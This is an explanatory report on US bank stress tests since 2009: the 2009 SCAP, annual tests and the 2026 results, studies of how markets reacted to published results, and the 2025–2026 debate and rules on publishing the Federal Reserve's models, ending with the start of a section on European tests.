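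Opponents said the rule would stop examiners from acting early, and one pointed out that regulations had not kept up with banks' products before the 2008 crisis. Others feared that banks would neglect controls to improve their short-term results. The agencies replied that they expect banks to operate prudently and would deal with any material financial risk. That reply is least reassuring about risks that do not appear in a bank's accounts until after they cause damage, such as weak defenses against hackers. In October 2026 the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged regulators to scrap the new limits because they could hinder oversight of such risks, which AI is increasing, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

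The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. The number of public orders may well fall. The public would also need yearly totals of MRAs and informal actions to tell whether supervisors were moving cases into private channels or dropping them. The agencies could publish those totals without naming any bank.

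## Published stress test results of US banks since 2009

In May 2009, federal agencies published loss estimates for 19 of the country's largest banking groups at once, weak and strong alike, while all of them were still open. An enforcement order, by contrast, reveals the problems of one weak bank at a time. Shortly before the 2009 release, Sloan wrote in *Stress Tests Touch Off Debate on Disclosure* that what regulators learned from examinations had for decades been "tantamount to state secrets". The Federal Reserve now publishes stress test loss estimates every year.

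### The 2009 test

By early 2009, the government had lent to banks, guaranteed their debt and bought shares in them. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, point out that none of this showed investors which banks were sound. John Dugan, then Comptroller of the Currency, recalled in a speech (OCC, 2010) that policymakers first concentrated on proposals to buy banks' "toxic assets". They soon turned to Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner's idea of a stress test that the government would run in public.

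The government announced the stress test, later named the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP), on February 10, 2009. It covered every US bank holding company with more than $100 billion of assets. These 19 companies held about $10 trillion, two thirds of all US bank assets. Some analysts feared that the government would use the results to nationalize weak banks, and others expected it to hide the banks' weaknesses.

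The test had three steps:

1. Each bank estimated its losses and revenues for the next two years under two scenarios. In the harsher one, the economy shrank by 3.3% in 2009 and grew by only 0.5% in 2010, house prices fell another 22% in 2009, and unemployment averaged 8.9% in 2009 and 10.3% in 2010.
2. More than 150 examiners, economists and other specialists from the three federal agencies challenged these estimates, asked for more confidential data and made their own projections.
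3. They compared each bank's projected capital with two targets. Common shareholders' capital had to be at least 4% of risk-weighted assets, and tier 1 capital, which also includes some preferred shares, had to be at least 6%. Any shortfall was the bank's "capital gap".

Ordinary examinations cover one bank at a time. In the stress test, supervisors could compare 19 banks' answers to the same questions, so a bank with implausibly low loss estimates stood out.

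On April 24 the Federal Reserve published a 20-page paper on its methods. The banks learned their own results privately that day but could not reveal them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal officials privately issue banks’ ‘stress tests’ results*. The agencies published each bank's result on May 7, after the stock market closed.

The Federal Reserve (2009) estimated that the 19 companies could lose about $600 billion over two years in the harsher scenario. Ten of them needed a combined $185 billion of extra capital. They had already covered $110 billion of this, mainly by raising or contracting for new capital, leaving $75 billion still to raise. Their individual shortfalls ranged from $0.6 billion to $33.9 billion.

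A bank that could not raise the capital it needed from private investors could get it from the Treasury, which would buy preferred shares that converted into common shares if the bank needed them to stay well capitalized. The government had published the conversion price in February, so existing shareholders could work out how much of the bank they might lose. According to *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2015), the ten banks and several others raised $100 billion of common equity, and only one of the 19 used the Treasury backstop. That bank was GMAC, a car lender now called Ally Financial.

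### The argument over naming banks

Publishing the results was controversial even inside the Federal Reserve, according to the International Business Times' *Bernanke*. Opponents feared it would harm the weaker banks. They could also cite the traditional argument that confidentiality encourages candor.

Hennessey set out the arguments for and against publication in *Should bank stress test results be public?* as the banks received their results. Publication would give everyone who dealt with a bank the same information about it. But a bank healthy enough to survive could still rank near the bottom of the list, and the ranking might damage it. The Federal Reserve tried to prevent such damage by warning that a bank's need for capital "is not a measure of the current solvency or viability of the firm".

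Officials seem to have decided late to publish the results. In late April a former regulator told American Banker that three or four weeks earlier officials "were not going to make anything public". Geithner defended the decision in the *Statement from Treasury Secretary Tim Geithner Regarding the Treasury Capital Assistance Program* (2009), arguing that individuals and markets needed the information to judge banks' strength. Credibility was another reason to publish. Investors who expected a whitewash had little reason to believe a bare assurance that the banks were sound, but they could compare detailed loss estimates with their own.

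Dugan thought it was safe to name banks only because the Treasury already had money available to fill their capital shortfalls. In a speech summarized by the OCC, he said that publishing individual results without that money would have been "very risky and very possibly counterproductive". Creditors would have had an obvious reason to withdraw their funding from a bank with a published shortfall and no way to fill it.

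In *Lessons from the Crisis Stress Tests* (2010), Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, considered a compromise for future tests. Supervisors would publish their assumptions and methods but keep each bank's result secret. The largest banks would have to disclose more about their own risks so that investors could make their own forecasts. Tarullo saw this as a way to open supervisors' methods to discussion and strengthen market discipline. But investors would still lack the confidential loan data behind the supervisors' estimates.

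By 2010 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, was calling disclosure an important part of the test's success and considering more of it. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, suggested that regulators plan how to make bank supervision more transparent. Sloan had reported that some people wanted CAMELS ratings published next, but the agencies kept those secret. Stress test results are easier to publish without accusing anyone of running a bank badly, because they describe losses in a recession that may never happen, whereas a CAMELS rating judges a bank's actual condition and its managers.

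### Annual tests and public objections

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to run annual stress tests of bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. The threshold is now $100 billion, and the smaller companies above it generally take part every other year.

In 2011 the Federal Reserve began the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review (CCAR), in which each bank submitted a plan for its dividends, share buybacks and capital. Unlike in 2009, it did not publish individual banks' results. It also did not name the banks whose plans it rejected, although some of them later announced the rejection themselves. It resumed publishing individual results in 2012 and began publishing its objections, with brief reasons, in 2013.

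From 2013 to 2019 the results came out in two stages, about a week apart. The first release, the Dodd-Frank Act stress test (DFAST), projected every bank's capital using standard assumptions about dividends. The second, CCAR, used each bank's own plans, which the Federal Reserve could object to on quantitative or qualitative grounds. An objection was quantitative if the bank's projected capital fell below a required minimum, and qualitative if supervisors found its methods for planning its capital inadequate, however much capital it had. A bank that received either kind of objection could not pay dividends or buy back shares without the Federal Reserve's permission.

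The qualitative objection was close to a published examination finding, because it made public that supervisors had found a weakness in how a named bank was run. In 2014 the Federal Reserve rejected five banks' plans, four of them on qualitative grounds. A rejection could embarrass a bank's senior managers. *The Information Content of Stress Test Announcements* (Guerrieri and Modugno, 2021) reports that the press often linked the 2012 resignation of Citigroup's chief executive to the rejection of its capital plans.

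The Federal Reserve ended the qualitative objection for most banks in 2019. Its examiners still assess how banks plan their capital, but they now give their opinions confidentially, through ordinary supervision, so the public learns less about banks' capital planning than it did in 2013. The numerical results stayed public, and in 2020 the Federal Reserve replaced the quantitative objection with a capital requirement calculated from them.

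### The June 2026 results

In the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve modeled a severe global recession in which US unemployment rose to 10%, output fell by 4.6%, and house prices fell by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%. On June 24, the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that the 32 banks in the test would lose more than $708 billion in this scenario. Their combined capital ratio would drop from 12.8% to 11.2%, and every bank would stay above the 4.5% minimum.

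The drop was smaller than in recent years. Terris and Shahbaz (2026) described the projected losses as the lowest in at least seven years, but in dollars they were higher than in 2025, when the Federal Reserve (2025) projected losses of nearly $550 billion and a fall in the ratio from 13.4% to 11.6%. Only 22 banks took part in 2025, so the two totals are not fully comparable. The 2026 scenario was milder for output and house prices but harsher for commercial property and shares. The Federal Reserve (2026) attributed the smaller drop mainly to higher interest income, which more than offset larger loan losses.

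Individual banks' results differ widely from the averages. In the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026), 17 of the 32 banks lose money before tax over the nine quarters of the imagined recession. Projected losses on loans range from 0.7% at the brokerage company Charles Schwab to 20.7% at Synchrony, a credit card lender.

For each bank, the Federal Reserve publishes the starting, lowest and final values of several capital ratios, along with its revenue and its losses on seven types of loan. Readers can use these figures to see how a bank fares in the test's recession. Ally, the one company that needed the Treasury's backstop in 2009, started the 2026 test with a capital ratio of 10.2%. The Federal Reserve's *Appendix A* lists its risk-weighted assets as $152.8 billion, so it had about $15.6 billion of capital.

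| Ally's path over nine quarters | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Capital at the start (10.2% of $152.8 billion) | 15.6 |
| Revenue minus expenses | +7.7 |
| Provisions for bad loans | −10.1 |
| Losses on securities | −0.4 |
| Other losses | −0.2 |
| Loss before tax, as published | −3.1 |
| Other changes in capital | about −0.7 |
| Capital at the end (7.8% of $151.6 billion) | 11.8 |

The first four changes add up to −3.0 rather than −3.1 because the published figures are rounded. The "other changes" are the remainder needed to reach the final ratio, and include dividends on preferred shares and regulatory deductions. More than half of the $10.0 billion in loan losses comes from consumer loans other than mortgages and credit cards, a category that includes car loans.

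Ally's ratio is at its lowest, 7.8%, when the test ends. Other banks recover earlier, such as Bank of America, whose ratio falls from 11.4% to 9.9% and then rises to 10.8%. Supervisors focus on the lowest point because a bank that runs out of capital halfway through a recession cannot wait for the recovery.

### The stress capital buffer

Since 2020, a bank's result has normally determined part of its capital requirement, called the stress capital buffer:

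stress capital buffer = starting ratio − lowest ratio + one year of planned dividends as a share of risk-weighted assets

If the answer is below 2.5%, the buffer is 2.5%. The bank's full requirement is then:

capital requirement = 4.5% minimum + stress capital buffer + surcharge for the largest global banks

A bank that falls below the full requirement faces limits on dividends, buybacks and bonuses but can keep operating. The buffer is meant to absorb losses, so the lowest ratio in the test only has to stay above the 4.5% minimum.

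Ally's ratio fell by 2.5 points before rounding, according to the Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables* (2026). If its planned dividends equaled 0.2% of risk-weighted assets, the formula would give a buffer of 2.7% and a requirement of 7.2%.

The 2026 stress test results did not change any bank's capital requirement. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve's board voted to keep the existing capital buffers until 2027 because it was still taking public comments on the models that produce the results. Ally therefore kept its 2.6% buffer from the 2024 test. A bank that had never had a buffer based on a test got the 2.5% minimum, according to the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026).

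| Bank | Starting ratio, 2026 test | Lowest ratio, 2026 test | Buffer in force | Full requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 10.2% | 7.8% | 2.6% | 7.1% |
| Citizens | 10.6% | 8.6% | 4.5% | 9.0% |
| First Citizens | 11.2% | 6.7% | 2.5% | 7.0% |
| JPMorgan Chase | 14.6% | 12.6% | 2.5% | 11.5% |

Citizens and First Citizens, which are unrelated banks, show how much a frozen requirement can differ from the one the latest result would imply. Citizens has a 4.5% buffer because its ratio fell by 4.0 points in the 2024 test, but in 2026 it fell by only 2.0 points. First Citizens' ratio fell by 4.5 points in 2026, which would normally mean a buffer of at least 4.5% and a requirement of at least 9.0%, but its actual requirement is 7.0%. First Citizens had enough capital to meet the higher figure, so the freeze did not hide a shortfall. But someone who looked only at the requirements would conclude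 that Citizens was the riskier bank, even though the 2026 test projected a larger fall for First Citizens.

### What investors learned in 2009

Peristiani and colleagues studied whether the 2009 test gave investors new information. Their working paper became a 2014 article with Morgan as first author. They used the shares of 18 of the 19 companies, leaving out GMAC because its shares did not trade publicly. The test found capital gaps at nine of the 18. The researchers measured abnormal returns over three days around each of four events, including the release of the results on May 7.

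Investors had apparently worked out which banks would need help more than two months before the government named them. Between February 23 and 25, the Treasury published the terms of its backstop, and Bernanke told the Senate that there was no reason to formally nationalize a bank "when it just isn't necessary". Shares in the nine banks that later had capital gaps jumped, while shares in the other nine barely moved beyond what the overall market's movement explained.

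When the results came out, shares in the banks with capital shortfalls rose again, probably because investors had feared worse. Analysts had expected a total shortfall of $100–200 billion, and the actual figure was $75 billion.

To find out whether the *size* of each gap was news, Peristiani and colleagues needed to know what gap investors had expected at each bank. They used the February share price reaction as a substitute, reasoning that the banks with the largest expected gaps had gained most from the government's reassurance. In simplified form, they estimated:

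abnormal return in May = a + b × capital gap + c × abnormal return in February

The estimate of b was negative, so of two banks with the same reaction in February, the one with the larger gap tended to do worse in May. Peristiani and colleagues concluded that investors knew which banks had gaps but not how large the gaps were.

This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is thin because it comes from only 18 banks and uses the February reaction to measure expectations. Shares in a bank close to failure tend to swing widely on any news, so the February reaction might partly measure how fragile a bank was.

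Neretina, Sahin and de Haan (2014), in *Banking stress test effects on returns and risks*, a Dutch central bank working paper, challenged the finding that share prices rose when the results came out. They estimated average gains of 17.3% for banks with gaps and 11.3% for the others, but neither gain was statistically significant once they accounted for all the banks receiving their results on the same day.

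A simplified calculation shows why this matters so much. Suppose the abnormal returns of *n* banks each have a standard deviation of *s*, and the correlation between any two of them is *r*. The margin of error of their average depends on:

standard error = *s* × √((1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *n*)

If the returns of 18 banks are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 12% (an invented figure), the standard error of their average is 2.8%, and an average gain of 14.3% is about five times the standard error. If the correlation between the banks' returns is 0.5, the standard error rises to 8.7%. The same gain is then only 1.6 times the standard error and could well be chance, because the 18 banks provide about as much evidence as two independent ones.

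Neretina and colleagues therefore showed that the average gain was uncertain, not that the results had no effect. Their correction also applies to the average reaction, so it does not directly test whether banks with larger gaps did worse. They still found significant rises of 31.6% for banks with gaps and 10.7% for the others after the February reassurance.

The two studies agree more closely about credit default swaps. These contracts insure a lender against a company's failure to repay its debts, and the yearly premium, called the spread, rises when investors think failure is more likely. Neretina and colleagues found that spreads fell by an average of 1.15 percentage points for companies with gaps and 0.55 points for the others when the results came out. The fall for companies without gaps was statistically significant. Peristiani and colleagues found a similar difference between the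 groups, with spreads falling about 0.59 points more for companies with gaps. Creditors seem to have been reassured, although these averages cover fewer companies than the share price results.

### How averages hide information

Once the tests became annual, investors knew the release dates in advance and had time to form expectations. Results could then be better than expected for some banks and worse for others, and investors' reactions would cancel out in an average.

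Flannery and colleagues averaged the size of each bank's abnormal return, ignoring its direction. Because shares move a little every day, this average is never zero, so they compared it with the usual size of movements before the release. They studied nine release dates between 2009 and 2015, with 17 tested banks at first and 23 by the end.

| Release | Average abnormal return | Average size, ignoring direction | Usual size |
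|---|---|---|---|
| SCAP, May 2009 | +3.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| CCAR, March 2011 | −2.2% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| CCAR, March 2012 | +4.3% | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| DFAST, March 2014 | −0.4% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| DFAST, March 2015 | +2.0% | 2.1% | 1.1% |

After the March 2014 release, the average return was not statistically different from zero, but the typical movement was nearly twice its usual size. Across all nine dates, movements averaged 2.75% in size, compared with a usual 1.52%. Without 2009, these figures fall to 2.04% and 1.31%, but the difference remains significant.

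The 2009 row depends heavily on its comparison period, the calmer months after the test. Compared with the turbulent months before the test, when movements averaged 6.5%, the reaction was not statistically significant.

Investors also traded tested banks' shares more than expected. Over the three days around a release, the excess volume averaged 1.6% of outstanding shares, or 0.7% excluding 2009. The reactions were stronger at banks with more debt relative to their market value, where information about potential losses matters most.

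Shares in a group of 39 to 53 large banks that the Federal Reserve had not tested moved almost as much, by an average of 2.38%. Flannery and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the results contained information about the whole industry. Untested banks whose shares usually moved with those of tested banks reacted more, which fits that explanation, but other banking news on the same days could have produced the same pattern. The clearest effect of the bank-by-bank results is the small extra movement in tested banks' shares, 0.37 percentage points.

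### Whether official results displace private research

Economists have worried that official test results could make private research less profitable. An analyst who spends months estimating a bank's losses gains little if the Federal Reserve is about to publish a figure that everyone trusts more. Share prices would then contain less independent information, and supervisors could learn less from them.

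Flannery and colleagues found no sign that publishing stress test results reduced private research on banks. Compared with other large banks, the original group of tested banks gained more than four analysts each after 2009, and the analysts' earnings forecasts did not become significantly less accurate. The tests may not have attracted these analysts, since investors had other reasons to watch the largest banks closely after a crisis, but the findings make a large loss of private research unlikely.

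The study also examined whether banks changed their behavior. Banks did not consistently cut back on the types of loan for which the Federal Reserve predicted higher losses than the banks themselves did, and tested banks did not borrow less from other financial institutions. However, the lending data were too coarse to show whether banks had switched to different borrowers within a category. Apart from 2009, the study covers a fairly calm period in which few banks failed the tests, so publishing a bad result during a panic might have quite different effects.

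### Resilience or dividends

A bank's shares could rise after a good result because investors think the bank is safer or because they expect larger dividends. Guerrieri and Modugno used the two-stage releases of 2013 to 2019 to separate these explanations. The first release had no direct consequences for dividends, while the second revealed whether the Federal Reserve would allow them. They studied up to 25 US banks and left out the first release of 2016 because the Brexit referendum result came the next day.

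For the first release, they measured each bank's surprise as the change in its lowest tier 1 capital ratio since the previous year's test. An improvement of one percentage point was associated with a 0.22% rise in the share price overnight and a fall of about 0.004 percentage points in the credit default swap spread. The fall in spreads suggests that investors thought the bank was less likely to default. Expectations of higher dividends could explain the rise in the share price but not the fall in the spread, because paying out more capital does not make a bank's debt safer.

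The second release had a different effect. When the Federal Reserve objected to a bank's plan or withheld approval, the bank's shares fell by about 2.1%, but its credit default swap spread did not change significantly. Shareholders were losing dividends, while creditors had already learned about the bank's resilience the week before.

The result for creditors is statistically clear but tiny. A fall of 0.004 percentage points lowers the cost of insuring $10 million of debt by about $400 a year. The measure of surprise is imperfect because investors could have predicted part of the change from a bank's published accounts. If they did, the reaction to the new information could be somewhat larger than measured.

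### Why a price reaction does not prove a public benefit

A large movement in a bank's share price shows that investors have changed their minds about what the shares are worth, but the public may gain nothing from this. If one investor sells to another just before bad news, the buyer takes a loss that the seller would have taken, and the economy as a whole is no richer. Earlier news can help society only if it leads someone to act differently, such as a bank raising capital sooner or lenders no longer avoiding a sound bank.

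Shareholders can gain at the public's expense. In the studies of 2009, bank share prices rose most after the reassurance in February, before supervisors had published any results. They may have risen partly because investors expected taxpayers to bear losses that would otherwise have fallen on shareholders.

The strongest evidence that publishing the 2009 results benefited the public is the $100 billion of common equity that banks raised afterward. Publication may have made this money easier to raise, because investors could see the size of each bank's capital gap and knew that the Treasury would cover what private buyers would not. But supervisors had also ordered the ten banks with gaps to fill them, and they could have given that order privately. The order, the published results and the Treasury backstop all affected the same banks within a few months, so their effects are hard to separate.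 Kleymenova and Tomy could compare public enforcement orders with secret ones, but no group of large banks took the 2009 test with the same access to public money and kept their results secret.

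## Whether to publish the stress test models and scenarios

The Federal Reserve has published results for each tested bank every year since 2012, but until October 2025 it kept most of the equations behind them secret. Depositors and investors can use the results to judge how a bank might fare in a recession. A bank that had the equations could use them to improve its next result without becoming safer.

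Stress test models are harder to handle than examination reports. A supervisor can give a bank its own report and keep it from everyone else. But the supervisor has to hide the models from the banks themselves to prevent gaming, so the banks can't check how it calculated their capital requirements.

### What banks could see before 2025

The test combines 21 models, according to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). Some project losses on loans or trading, and others project revenue. They combine features of the imagined recession with data about the bank. A much simplified model for one kind of loan might be:

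projected loss rate = a + b × rise in unemployment + c × fall in property prices

If each kind of loan has its own coefficients, a bank that knows them can calculate in advance how any mix of loans would perform. In 2019 the Federal Reserve began publishing more about the models' structure and listed their most important variables, so banks could tell that unemployment mattered but could not reproduce the calculation.

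The Federal Reserve was more open about the scenarios than about the models. Since 2013 it has explained how it designs the scenarios, and it gave banks the final version by February 15 each year. But the test used balance sheets from the previous December 31, so banks learned the details of the hypothetical recession too late to prepare for it.

### Gaming the test and copying the model

In 2010 Tarullo considered publishing the methods while keeping each bank's result secret. By 2016 a poor result could stop a bank from paying dividends, and he argued against fully disclosing the models. "Full disclosure would permit firms to game the system", he said in a speech quoted in Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). He expected banks to choose assets that suited the model and to take risks that it measured badly.

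Suppose a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets learns that the stress test model projects losses of 8% on loans to shop owners and 4% on loans to warehouse owners. It moves $5 billion from shops to warehouses. Its projected losses fall by $200 million, which could reduce its capital requirement by about 0.2 percentage points. But the bank's own records suggest that its warehouse loans, which pay more interest, would lose 10%. If the model is right about the shops, the bank has added $100 million to its likely losses while reducing its required capital. An AI developer could similarly raise an AI model's score by training it on the questions in a known evaluation.

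A bank could also make temporary changes, such as buying a hedge shortly before the test date and dropping it afterwards. Federal Reserve governor Barr (2025) predicts both kinds of gaming in his dissent, *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*.

Barr also worries that banks will copy the supervisor's model. If the official model determines a bank's capital requirement, the bank has less reason to pay for a different one. Banks would then share the model's mistakes, and might all buy the assets whose risks it underestimates. Barr calls this a "model monoculture". Supervisors would also gain less from comparing their own loss estimates with the banks', as they could in the 2009 test.

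### When secrecy makes banks too cautious

Keeping stress test models secret can discourage banks from gaming the tests, but it can also discourage useful lending. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) presents an economic model of this trade-off. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the trade-off works.

A bank can buy Treasury bonds or make business loans that would earn it $3 million more. Failing the stress test would cost it $12 million. It doesn't know the supervisor's model, but it can imagine ten equally likely versions, three of which would make it fail if it lent. It will lend only if:

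extra profit from lending > chance of failing × cost of failing

The right side is 30% × $12 million = $3.6 million, so the bank buys the bonds. It would have passed under seven of the ten versions, but it can't know which version the supervisor is using.

If the supervisor reveals the model, the bank lends in those seven cases. Suppose that in five of them the loans benefit the economy by $2 million per case, while in the other two the model has missed a serious risk and the loans do harm. The benefits of publication total 5 × $2 million = $10 million, so publication is better than secrecy only if the harm in the two bad cases averages less than $5 million.

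The supervisor could instead keep the model secret and make the test easier. If only two of the ten versions would fail the bank, its expected cost drops to $2.4 million and it lends. Leitner and Williams find that an easier test can solve the problem of excessive caution, but that some disclosure may still be worthwhile in at least two situations:

- **Banks have a strong appetite for risk.** If the loans earned an extra $5 million, the bank in the example would lend even under the original secret test. Revealing the model would at least stop it from lending in the three cases where it would fail.
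- **Capital shortfalls are not very costly.** Gaming then does less damage, so the extra lending is more likely to be worth it.

In an earlier version of the paper, Leitner and Williams (2017) also found that complete secrecy is the wrong policy if the regulator can choose the pass mark but is very uncertain about the banks' characteristics, because a single secret standard might frighten some banks and barely restrain others.

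Disclosure can be partial. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2020) find that, under some conditions, the best policy is a cutoff rule, in which the regulator reveals only which side of a threshold its model falls on. For example, a supervisor might tell banks whether it considers warehouse loans especially risky without publishing the loss rate. The 2025 proposal called for much more disclosure than this.

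### What is known about banks' behavior

Evidence on how much banks would game a published model is limited. Flannery and colleagues found no consistent shift away from loans that the Federal Reserve judged more harshly than the banks did, but those banks had seen only the model's results, not its equations. They knew that a broad category of loans did badly, but not which loans within it the model treated too leniently.

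The 2026 test gave banks a better opportunity for gaming because the Federal Reserve published its proposed scenarios in October 2025, about two months before the date of the balance sheets it would test. Cook (2026), another Federal Reserve governor, warned in *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* that banks could use such a gap to rearrange their securities and "change their answers to score better". But Cook noted that banks had less to gain in 2026 because the results would not change their capital requirements. A lack of gaming that year would therefore be weak evidence that banks would not game later tests.

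The harm from secrecy is also uncertain. In their article for Duke, Leitner and Williams point to evidence that banks lend less when they are unsure about regulation, but that evidence does not measure the harm from hiding stress test models. According to Barr, the Federal Reserve acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much.

### The banks' lawsuit and the case for publication

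On December 23, 2024, the Federal Reserve said it would seek comment on major changes to the stress test, citing an "evolving legal landscape". Bank trade groups sued it the same month. The plaintiffs included the American Bankers Association, the Ohio Bankers League and the Bank Policy Institute (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests*, 2025). They complained that opaque models made capital requirements volatile (Hintze, 2026).

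The legal argument is based on the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it. Since 2020 the stress test has helped set each large bank's capital requirement, so the banks argue that the models work like a rule and should go through the same procedure. SIFMA and other financial trade groups (2026) called transparency and public feedback "critical" to the Federal Reserve's compliance with the act.

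Publishing the models might also let outsiders find mistakes in them. Kupiec argues in *A regulatory stress test to-do list* that secrecy prevents independent checks on the models' accuracy, and uses data from the 2008 crisis to show that inaccurate models could lead banks to put resources in the wrong places. This objection is serious because a hidden error can distort lending at every tested bank. Stephen Miran, a governor who supported the proposal, similarly argued in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that the test had never faced the scrutiny that disclosure would bring.

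Volatility is a weaker reason to publish, because the Federal Reserve could reduce it without revealing anything, by averaging each bank's results over two years. If a bank's calculated buffer jumped from 3% to 5% and stayed there, its actual buffer would rise to 4% in the first year and 5% in the second.

The two sides asked the court to pause the lawsuit while the Federal Reserve prepared to disclose its models and propose a process for public comment. By September 2025 they had extended the pause to October 15, according to PwC's *Our Take* (2025). On October 24, the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to issue the proposal.

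### The 2025 proposal

The Federal Reserve published the models along with the proposal, before anyone could comment on whether to publish them. The documents give the equations, variables and coefficients, list each model's assumptions and limitations, and discuss the alternatives that staff considered. Barr objected that the Federal Reserve should have asked first, because it cannot take the details back. If publication turns out to be a mistake, the Federal Reserve can make the models secret again only by changing them substantially.

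The proposal would make this kind of disclosure annual. The table includes dates from a summary by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

| | Before the proposal | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Some information on structure and key variables | Full documentation by May 15 each year |
| Material model changes | No routine public comment | Public comment, with a response before the change takes effect |
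| Scenarios | Final version by February 15 | Draft by October 15, at least 30 days for comment, final version by February 15 |
| Date of the balance sheets tested | December 31 | September 30 |

The new balance sheet date deals with much of Cook's concern. Banks would see the draft scenarios only after September 30, when it would be too late to rearrange their assets. The date does less to stop banks from gaming the models. A bank could read the documentation in May and adjust its loans before the end of September, and it could expect most of the equations to stay the same from year to year. The proposal also explains in more detail how the Federal Reserve chooses its scenarios, which would make the next test's hypothetical recession easier to predict.

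The Federal Reserve expects four benefits from publication: public confidence that the test is fair, better models, easier planning for banks and stronger market discipline. The last is the least certain, because investors can now study the equations but, unlike banks, still lack the confidential loan data that the Federal Reserve feeds into them.

### Whether publication makes the test weaker

Barr also expects public comment to weaken the test gradually. Banks have a strong reason to challenge a model that overstates their losses but no reason to report one that understates them. If the Federal Reserve fixes mainly the errors that banks point out, capital requirements will tend to fall even if each correction is justified. Academics could report models that understate losses, but they have less money at stake.

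The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026) counts five responses in the first round of comments, which covered the proposed 2026 scenarios. One commenter could not reproduce the Federal Reserve's figures for several variables from the published documentation, a problem that outsiders can find only if the agency publishes its work. Another called the main recession scenario and the accompanying market shock too severe and implausible. The final scenarios were similar to the draft, so this round did not noticeably soften the test. Five comments on one year's scenarios are too few to show how repeated lobbying over the models would affect the test.

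The effects of the proposed model changes are easier to measure. Barr calculated that the new models for credit, market and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, equivalent to roughly $115 billion of capital. The Federal Reserve said in its proposal that changes to its revenue model would largely offset this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely on banks' own estimates of their non-interest income, such as fees, and banks would have a reason to make those estimates optimistic.

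These model changes are separate from the decision to publish. The Federal Reserve could have made the same changes in secret, and outsiders would then have found it harder to dispute them.

### The freeze and the final rules

Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, defended the February 2026 decision to freeze capital buffers until 2027 as a chance to "correct any deficiencies" in the models, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, arguing that public comment was already making the test stagnate by leaving requirements at "outdated levels". The freeze spared banks from requirements based on possibly flawed models, but it also stopped the Federal Reserve from responding to the risks that the 2026 test found.

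Barr also objected that the Federal Reserve had adopted several model changes that made the 2026 test milder. Those changes and higher interest income may help explain why banks' total capital ratio fell that year by the least since 2020 (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*).

The board adopted the reforms on September 30, 2026, again by a vote of 6–1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The fullest account is 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, in Chinese. The two final rules closely follow the 2025 proposals. The Federal Reserve will take comments every year on scenarios and material model changes, and from 2028 it will average the results of banks tested in two consecutive years. It expects the reforms to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. Banks with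 large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count, which should make it harder to prepare for a single shock.

The Federal Reserve also asked for further comments on its model of non-interest income, part of the revenue model that Barr had doubted. Barr cast the only vote against the reforms, while the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association welcomed them. The rules give the banks much of what they sued for. 鲍 describes the lawsuit as background but reports no judgment or settlement.

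Some critics would rather separate the test from capital requirements. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, wants supervisors to use stress tests to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Barr had proposed something similar in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). PwC summarizes the plan as a return to standard capital buffers set by regulation, with extra requirements for particular banks where necessary.

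Separating the stress test from capital requirements would weaken the arguments both for and against publication. A bank would gain less by gaming a test that did not set its capital requirement, and would have a weaker claim to see the equations in advance. But neither argument would disappear, because the results might still move the bank's share price and supervisors could still use them to demand more capital. Cook suggests a smaller step, with the Federal Reserve keeping the main test and adding exploratory scenarios that do not directly determine capital requirements. Supervisors could use these to look for risks that the published scenarios miss.

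## Europe's published stress tests and capital requirements

European supervisors published reassuring stress test results in 2010 and 2011, and governments soon had to rescue banks that had passed. According to *Capital Market Consequences of EU Bank Stress Tests* (Ellahie, 2012), the European Union decided to name individual banks in the results partly because investors had reacted well to the 2009 US test.

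European stress tests rely more on banks' own projections than American ones do. Each large bank projects its losses under a common scenario, and supervisors then challenge the figures, as Niepmann and Stebunovs explain in *Modeling Your Stress Away*. The table compares the three European tests that had a pass mark and named the banks.

| | July 2010 | July 2011 | October 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
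| Banks tested | 91 | 90 | 130 |
| EU output in the bad scenario, compared with the forecast | 3 points lower over two years | 4 points lower over two years | 7 points lower over three years |
| Pass mark (capital ratio) | 6% | 5%, on a stricter definition of capital | 5.5%, on a stricter definition again |
| Banks that failed | 7 | 8 | 25 |
| Combined shortfall | €3.5 billion | €2.5 billion | €25 billion |
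| Backstop | National governments | National governments | National governments |

### The 2010 test

The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), a body of national regulators, tested 22 banks in 2009 but did not publish results for individual banks. By June 2010 investors doubted that Greece and several other countries could repay their debts, and EU leaders decided to publish the next results bank by bank.

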